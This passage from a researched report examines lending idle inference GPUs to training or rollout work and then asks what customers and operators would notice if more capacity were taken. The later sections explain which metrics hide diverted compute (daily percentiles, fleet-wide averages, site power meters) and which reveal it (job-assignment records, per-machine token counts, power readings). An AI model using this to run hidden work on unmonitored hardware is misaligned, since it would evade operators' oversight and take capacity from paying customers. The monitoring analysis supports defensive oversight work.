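| Limit | 500 | 150 | 1,000 | 450 |
| Customers only | 315 | 118 | 716 | 313 |
| ROSE | 338 | 136 | 838 | 398 |
| Reassigning whole GPUs as load changes | 1,166 | 136 | 2,426 | 565 |
| Prism | 973 | 115 | 1,625 | 352 |

ROSE stayed within all four limits. Reassigning whole GPUs broke three of them, because customers had to wait for the rollout model to unload and their own model to load. Prism, the memory-sharing system for rarely used models, broke both limits for the first token. Permanently splitting the memory in half did even worse on later tokens, at about 1.5 seconds for the small model and 7 seconds for the large one. With its memory rules but without its slack calculation, ROSE slightly exceeded the limit for later tokens.

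The limits for later tokens are loose, though. At 150 milliseconds per token, a customer gets fewer than 7 tokens a second, and at 450 milliseconds only about 2. MLPerf's looser test allows at most 80 milliseconds per token. The small model took 118 milliseconds even without rollouts, so a provider that promised MLPerf speeds could not have lent any capacity in this setup without first reducing its own load.

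When Gao and colleagues doubled the number of customer requests, the small model's time to first token rose to 459 milliseconds and its time for each later token rose to 150.1 milliseconds, slightly over the limit. Rollouts took 15% longer. ROSE therefore slows rollouts before they seriously delay customers' requests, but at twice the original load it had almost no margin left for the small model.

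ROSE raised training throughput by 1.3 to 3.3 times on average, compared with systems that had only their own GPUs. Much of the gain comes from having more hardware. The small model had 8 GPUs of its own for rollouts and could borrow 16, while the large one had 16 and could borrow 64. The gain is therefore a poor measure of what share of a serving GPU the borrower received.

A better estimate comes from a separate test with the small model, in which adding 16 borrowed GPUs to the 8 dedicated ones made rollouts 1.69 times as fast. If speed grew in proportion to the number of GPUs, the 16 borrowed ones would have done the work of about 5.5 dedicated ones, or about a third of a dedicated GPU each. With only four borrowed GPUs, the figure is about half. Both figures are probably underestimates, because a few very long attempts hold up every training step no matter how many GPUs are available.

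The borrower also has to deliver new weights to the serving GPUs after every training step. For the 32-billion-parameter model, ROSE cut the delivery time from a few minutes to 21 seconds, mainly by sending only the weights that had changed. More than 95% of the weights stayed the same from one step to the next.

### Fine-tuning in the same batch

Other work needs much less memory if it can use the model weights that are already loaded. DeltaServe, a system by Chen, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), shares those weights with LoRA, a popular kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. The software company Nutanix supplied the request data from its coding assistant. In a representative 20-minute window, the average load was about 60% of the capacity provided, and Chen and colleagues report the same pattern over six months.

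The first half of a LoRA training step is almost the same calculation as prefill. DeltaServe therefore adds training examples to a batch of customer requests as if they were extra prompts. Before each step it predicts how long the combined batch will take:

step time = *a* × Σ(*n* + *d*)² + *b* × (*N* + *d*) + *g* × *F* + *e* × *K* + *c*

Here *n* is the length of each prompt, *N* the total length of all prompts, *d* the number of answers in progress, *F* the number of training tokens and *K* the size of the KV cache. The first term covers attention, in which tokens interact with one another, and the second covers the rest of the model's arithmetic. The other terms cover saving data for later use in training, reading the cache, and fixed overhead. DeltaServe estimates the constants before serving starts and keeps correcting them afterward. It adds training examples, shortest first, as long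 as the predicted time fits within the customers' latency limits.

The second half of the training step adjusts the add-on, which inference never does, so DeltaServe runs it as a separate program. This program can run during decode, when the chip has spare arithmetic capacity, but it pauses when a new prompt arrives. It checks for new prompts after each layer of the model, so they wait only briefly.

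Chen and colleagues replayed the Nutanix requests on four A100 GPUs running an eight-billion-parameter model, with limits of 400 milliseconds for the first token and 120 for each later one. DeltaServe met both limits for every request while training on 1,418 tokens a second. That was 39% more training than they got by using three GPUs for customers and one for training. The four shared GPUs therefore served all of the customers and also did about as much training as 1.4 dedicated GPUs, equivalent to about 35% of the four GPUs. An earlier system, LLMStation, trained about a third as fast and met the limits for only 85% of requests.

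No answer from DeltaServe exceeded the limits, but the average answer took 45% longer than in the arrangement with separate GPUs. Much of the time DeltaServe lends to training would therefore otherwise have gone to answering customers faster.

In a test on a single consumer GPU, DeltaServe processed 507 training tokens a second when it trained only while no customer work was ready to run, and the average answer took 2% longer. When it also added training examples to customers' batches, it processed 934 tokens a second. A little over half of the training in that test could therefore be done with little delay to customers. The rest depended on the provider's willingness to let answers slow toward the speed it had promised.

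Sharing GPUs between training and serving can even answer customers faster than keeping separate pools if two bursts of requests arrive close together. In a test with heavier bursts, DeltaServe answered requests in 20% less time on average than a setup with three GPUs reserved for serving, because it could stop training and use all four GPUs for customers.

Operators can also lend memory alone. Gopal and Kaffes stored parts of a large model in a neighboring GPU's unused memory and could fetch them 7.5 to 9.5 times as fast as from main memory. Storing half of a mixture-of-experts model's experts this way raised output by 48% to 110% compared with keeping them in main memory. The neighbor can reclaim its memory at any time, because main memory still holds a copy. Borrowed memory helps when a model is slightly too large for its own GPUs, but it adds no arithmetic capacity.

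### Would this work for a busy frontier model?

The studies rest on quite different kinds of evidence:

| Study | From production | Tested or simulated | Result | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Request times for little-used services | Sleep and wake-up for a week; one server for four hours | 38% or 46% of GPU-time | Assumes 5-second recovery and a borrower with endless work |
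| Liu and colleagues | Borrowers' running time and output on about 8,050 GPUs | Latency for ten pairs of workloads | Borrowers active 34.6% of the time; work of 2,170 GPUs | Little evidence on customers' latency in production |
| Gao and colleagues | Request data | Up to 64 serving GPUs | Training 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast | Models of 7 to 32 billion parameters; loose limits per token |
| Chen and colleagues | Load on one coding service | Four GPUs | Training equal to about 1.4 dedicated GPUs | One small model; borrower must use the same base model |

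The two studies got similar results, roughly 27% to 46% of the hardware, but this is partly a coincidence because they measured different things. Shi and colleagues count the time in which a borrower could have used a card, while Liu and colleagues count completed work. Neither result is a good estimate for a frontier model with heavy traffic, which differs from these services in several ways.

A busy replica almost never runs out of requests. If it averages 20 in progress and requests arrive independently, the chance that it is empty at any given moment is about two in a billion. It would never reach a 60-second idle threshold, and Valve would hardly ever start a borrower on it. The Ant Group platform for AI agents had GPU utilization of 61% even at night, so it is probably closer to a frontier fleet in this respect than the 1,100 cards in the ModelLess simulation.

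But the provider can empty a replica deliberately. If a model has 100 replicas and needs only 80, the router can stop sending requests to the other 20 and let them finish their current ones. ModelLess works somewhat like this, since it fills a model's active replicas to a set level before it activates another. The provider can then lend whole replicas of even the busiest model whenever demand is below its peak.

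Slow recovery also does less damage in a large pool. If a rarely used model is inactive, its next customer has to wait, but when 20 of a popular model's 100 replicas are on loan, the next customer goes to one of the other 80. If demand grows by 30% of capacity an hour, a 240-second recovery requires 2% of capacity in reserve, and a 5-second recovery requires 0.04%. The delay that cut the lendable share of Ant Group's little-used services to 8% would therefore matter little for a popular model, as long as demand rises gradually.

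A provider that aims to produce the first token within 2 seconds can't wait even 5 seconds for a replica to return, so it has to keep its reserve for sudden bursts loaded and ready. It can lend that reserve only to work that can stop within a fraction of a second, which rules out handing over the whole accelerator.

The second method is hard to apply to very large models because GPU memory is limited. ROSE could keep two models on each GPU because both were small. A frontier model may leave no room for another large one unless the provider gives up much of the KV cache. Borrowers avoid this problem if they use the model already loaded. They can fine-tune it, as in DeltaServe, or run extra inference, which needs no training software and can stop after any token.

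Large models also need many accelerators to be free at the same time. At Tencent, 32% of the services that used several GPUs had GPUs whose busy periods only partly overlapped. A borrowing job spread across those GPUs can run only when all of them are free, so Liu and colleagues lend a group only if its GPUs' busy periods overlap by at least 95%. With a system like DeepSeek's, where one copy of the decode system occupied 144 GPUs, the provider would have to free or share all 144 together.

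Heavy traffic also leaves less slack on each accelerator. ROSE and DeltaServe rely on the gap between how fast a customer's request could be answered and how fast it has to be. A provider with enough customers can instead use that gap to fit more requests into each batch, which would normally earn more. At the busiest hour, a well-run frontier fleet may therefore have almost nothing to lend beyond its reserve. In quieter hours it could lend many whole replicas, and even a five-minute cold start would take up only about 1% of an eight-hour night.

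## What would customers and operators notice if more were taken?

If someone took more than the lendable part of a fleet, customers on the cheapest services would lose capacity first. Next, a small share of interactive requests would become very slow, while the typical request stayed as fast as before. Customers would then face tighter usage limits, followed by refused requests and outages. The operator could find the missing capacity in its own records much earlier.

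### The cheapest work waits first

Providers decide in advance whose requests to delay. Google's *Flex inference* describes a flex service that runs on off-peak capacity and aims to answer within 1 to 15 minutes. When standard traffic spikes, Google may interrupt or drop flex requests. It doesn't move them to the standard service, so customers get an error and their software has to retry. When priority customers exceed their limit, Google processes the excess as standard requests instead of rejecting it, according to Google's *Priority inference*.

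Batch customers also lose capacity early, but they may be the last to notice. Anthropic's *Batch processing* says that most batches finish within an hour, but the deadline is 24 hours, so a batch could take twenty times as long as usual and still arrive on time. Anthropic warns that high demand can slow batches down and that more requests may then expire unanswered. In a two-hour shortage, a flex customer could get errors within minutes, while a batch customer might only find that a job finished at six o'clock instead of four. Timing every batch would give an early but noisy sign of a shortage, because the time also depends on the size of the batch and how much else the customer has submitted.

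### Slow requests get slower before typical ones

Suppose a service has 120 replicas and needs an average of 100 at its busiest hour. To keep the arithmetic simple, each replica handles one request at a time, the average answer takes 20 seconds, and requests arrive independently. A standard queueing formula, Erlang C, gives the waits as someone removes replicas:

| Replicas left | Requests that wait | Median wait | Mean wait | 99th-percentile wait |
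|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3% | 0 s | 0.03 s | 1 s |
| 110 | 24% | 0 s | 0.5 s | 6 s |
| 105 | 52% | 0.1 s | 2 s | 16 s |
| 102 | 78% | 4 s | 8 s | 44 s |

Losing ten replicas leaves the median wait at zero and adds less than half a second to the mean, but the 99th percentile rises from about 1 second to about 6. With fewer than 100 replicas, the queue grows for as long as the busy period lasts, so the operator has to refuse requests or find more machines. Ant Group's lending test had a similar pattern, with a median time to first token of under 0.2 seconds and a 99th percentile of 10 seconds.

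Even a high percentile can fail to show a shortage if it covers too long a period. If the busiest hour brings 6% of the day's requests and a tenth of those are slow, they make up only 0.6% of the day's requests, so the 99th percentile for the whole day hardly changes. The operator would have to calculate it hour by hour to see the shortage.

With batching, answers also slow down before anyone has to queue. In the earlier Llama 3 example, a token takes 20 milliseconds at 80% of maximum output. If a tenth of the replicas disappear, the others run at 89% and each token takes 36 milliseconds, so each customer gets 28 tokens a second instead of 50. That is still faster than most people read, so many chatbot users wouldn't notice, but an agent that writes thousands of tokens would take 80% longer to write them.

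### Tighter limits at busy hours

Anthropic both loosened and tightened its limits in the spring of 2026. Its subscribers have a usage allowance for each five-hour session and a weekly limit. Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026) doubled the five-hour allowance from March 13 to March 28, except between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays. Demand probably peaks during those hours because the American morning overlaps with the European afternoon.

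Before the promotion ended, subscribers noticed their allowance running out faster during those same six hours. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee confirmed the change in a thread on X after days of complaints. About 7% of users would reach limits they would not have reached before, but only around 2% of those on the Max 20x plan. The weekly limits stayed the same, so the change encouraged people to move their work to other hours without reducing the total they could do in a week.

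Anthropic's promotion notice gives no reason for the offer, but a later announcement links the company's usage limits to capacity. In May, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced the end of the peak-hour reduction in limits on Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for Pro and Max subscribers. Anthropic also doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on most paid plans. It attributed the changes to the Colossus 1 deal and its other recent compute agreements.

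DeepSeek has used prices for the same purpose. Chen reports in *AI by night* that the company introduced night discounts of up to 75% in February 2025, when daytime demand was straining its servers. In August 2026, DeepSeek (2026) announced new rates, with off-peak use at half the peak price. The Standard gives the peak hours as 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time, and reports that DeepSeek later extended the off-peak rate to whole weekends. Apparently demand falls enough over lunch to justify two cheaper hours. The newer prices are weaker evidence of a shortage than the 2025 discount, because DeepSeek had also raised its prices sharply and may simply have wanted more revenue when customers were willing to pay more.

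### When requests fail

OpenAI's outage of February 10, 2026, is probably the closest documented case to someone taking too much capacity. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had earlier reassigned some inference engines, and that one of the fleets serving GPT-5.2 to paying ChatGPT customers had not fully recovered its capacity, leaving less headroom than OpenAI expected. OpenAI mentions no trouble until the morning, when demand exceeded the fleet's remaining capacity and conversations failed at an elevated rate for 105 minutes.

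To recover, OpenAI deliberately rejected some requests and turned off some automatic retries, which would have added to the load. It also moved in engines from elsewhere and started new ones. Some of the borrowed capacity was incompatible and caused a second, smaller set of errors. Spare machines in one part of a fleet therefore can't always fill a gap in another at short notice.

A second shortage began on July 30 at about 6:20 a.m. Pacific time. According to OpenAI (2026), engineers started adding capacity at 7:26, after more than an hour of failures, and had restored service by 7:47. OpenAI promised monitoring that would detect pressure before conversations failed, and said it would check its reserves before and after moving capacity. Public API endpoints kept working throughout, so a customer who used only the API would not have noticed the shortage.

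### Faults that look like shortages

Customers often can't tell a shortage from a software fault. On the night of June 2, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, rejected requests with the error code for exceeding usage limits, although the limits weren't the cause. OpenAI (2026) traced the problem to a configuration change that overloaded shared infrastructure, including a system Codex relied on to count requests. Other customers waited longer than usual for answers to begin because their requests were delayed before reaching the model.

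An incident on March 4 is harder to classify. A safety mechanism had paused some of OpenAI's scheduling operations, but automated systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the queued changes ran at once and took many inference engines out of service. OpenAI (2026) reports about 30 minutes of errors and delays. The models were short of working replicas, but buying more chips would not have addressed the cause.

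Timing roughly indicates whether a problem is a shortage or a fault. A shortage usually comes when demand is high and eases when demand falls, while a fault begins with a change to the system and ends with a repair. OpenAI's two capacity outages both came on weekday mornings in the United States, and the June fault began at 9:46 p.m. Pacific time. Timing isn't a reliable guide, though, because February's shortage also began with an internal change, whose effect appeared only under the morning load.

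Complaints about worse answers, rather than slower ones, are poor evidence of a shortage. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) attributes a decline in August and September 2025 to bugs and denies that the company ever intentionally lowers quality because of demand. InfoQ (2025) quotes Anthropic's later account, which also denies doing so because of the time of day or server load.

Another round of complaints, in the spring of 2026, shows that the causes can overlap. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three product changes and says the systems running the models were unaffected. One change lowered the default amount of reasoning, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. Another, released on March 26, contained a bug that deleted earlier reasoning at every turn, which prevented the model from reusing cached text.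 Anthropic believes this bug made some customers' allowances run out faster than expected. It fixed the bug on April 10. If a subscriber's allowance ran out too soon during those two weeks, the cause might have been the new peak-hour limits, the bug or both.

Some customers didn't believe the explanation. Fortune (2026) reports that several canceled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response. Outsiders have no good way to check such accounts, and a provider may find a bug less embarrassing to admit than a shortage. But OpenAI has admitted to shortages, and Anthropic's account gives dates and version numbers and admits mistakes, which makes it more credible than a bare denial.

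### What the operator can see

An operator can check the state of its fleet directly instead of inferring it from slow answers. It can match readings from the chips with its records of which job each accelerator is assigned to. Lei and colleagues did this on their university cluster, attributing each second of recorded GPU activity to a job. The monitoring used less than 0.05% of the processors' time and produced 20 to 100 megabytes of compressed data per server per day. An operator can use such records to look for chips computing without a matching job, or for jobs that nobody in the company recognizes.

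Queue lengths also change before customers have anything to report. If batch work arrives faster than the fleet completes it, the operator can see the backlog grow for many hours before the first request reaches its 24-hour deadline.

The number of tokens each accelerator produces is also useful, but only when measured separately for each machine. Suppose 1,000 accelerators generate 600,000 tokens a second for customers, and 60 of them switch to other work. If the remaining 940 can handle the full load, the total doesn't change, and the fleet still averages 600 tokens a second per accelerator. The individual figures rise to about 638 for each of the 940 and fall to zero for each of the 60.

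Average utilization can hide the same kind of shift. In an experiment with eight GPUs, Lei and colleagues concentrated the requests on four of them and left the others lightly loaded. Average utilization stayed almost the same, but 95th-percentile latency rose by 80% and the GPUs' total energy use fell by 44%.

### What power readings add

Power draw is a good sign that a program is loaded on a chip, but a weaker sign that the program is doing anything. Lei and colleagues found that, in jobs of two hours or more, loaded but inactive periods made up 19.7% of the time a program was on the GPU and 10.7% of the energy. (The 15% given earlier for the same periods is a share of all assigned time, including time with no program loaded.) These figures count only pauses of at least five seconds. The share of time falls to 15.6% with a ten-second minimum and rises to 23.8% with a one-second minimum.

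All six types of GPU in the cluster drew more power when loaded but inactive than when empty, though the gap varied. The NVIDIA L40S in the earlier example drew about 110 watts loaded and 35 empty. In a controlled test, power was still elevated after 34 minutes of inactivity because the chip kept its clock speed high. A GPU recorded as empty is therefore worth investigating if it draws well above its empty level. On an assigned GPU, the same reading may only mean that a replica is idle.

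Such waiting is common in serving. Academic serving jobs spent 61% of their loaded time inactive. When Lei and colleagues replayed request records from commercial services on L40S GPUs, the figure ranged from 14% to 76%. The replays used one model on a small group of GPUs and counted even very short pauses, so their results are a poor estimate of inactive time in a commercial fleet.

To tell whether a chip is doing extra work, an operator needs to know how much power its customers' requests should take. *From Servers to Sites* shows that this is often predictable. Prefill takes a GPU to 80–90% of its rated power, and decode takes it to 40–60%. Total power rises with the number of requests in progress until it levels off. The study's software used that number and its changes to generate power records. For models that use all their weights for every token, the total energy in these records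 was typically within 5% of the measured value. For two mixture-of-experts models, the error was about 11%.

The software is meant for planning electricity supplies, but the same comparison could reveal unexplained work. A server that draws far more power than its requests account for is probably running something else. The test works best on a lightly loaded server, because additional requests barely change the power draw of a busy one.

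Readings from each server can clearly show extra work on a few machines, but a site meter is likely to miss it. *From Servers to Sites* simulates a site with 240 servers and finds that the standard deviation of power, as a share of the mean, falls from 58% for one server to 13% for the whole site. The servers' separate ups and downs largely cancel, leaving mainly the daily cycle. A single server at full rated power, with its share of the cooling, would add less than 1% to the site's average. A site-wide total can also stay high for ordinary reasons, as Ant Group's power reading may have done at night.

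More detailed power measurements can identify the kind of work a GPU is doing. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) recorded the power draw of an NVIDIA H200 ten million times a second, in five-second samples. From these recordings, software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not encountered. The test used only one GPU, and its readings were far more frequent than the once-a-second data that Lei and colleagues collected. If the method works as well across a fleet, an operator could recognize a training job on a machine that is supposed to be serving customers. To determine whether inference was for a customer or for someone else, the operator would still have to compare the work with its request records.

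Work that customers don't notice may therefore still be visible to the operator. Using idle accelerators at four in the morning may delay nobody, but it can show up in assignment records, individual machines' token counts and power readings. Noticing it depends on someone comparing those records with what they should contain. Before the February outage, OpenAI's fleet already had fewer engines than the company expected, and the improvements it promised afterward included better checks of actual capacity against expected levels.
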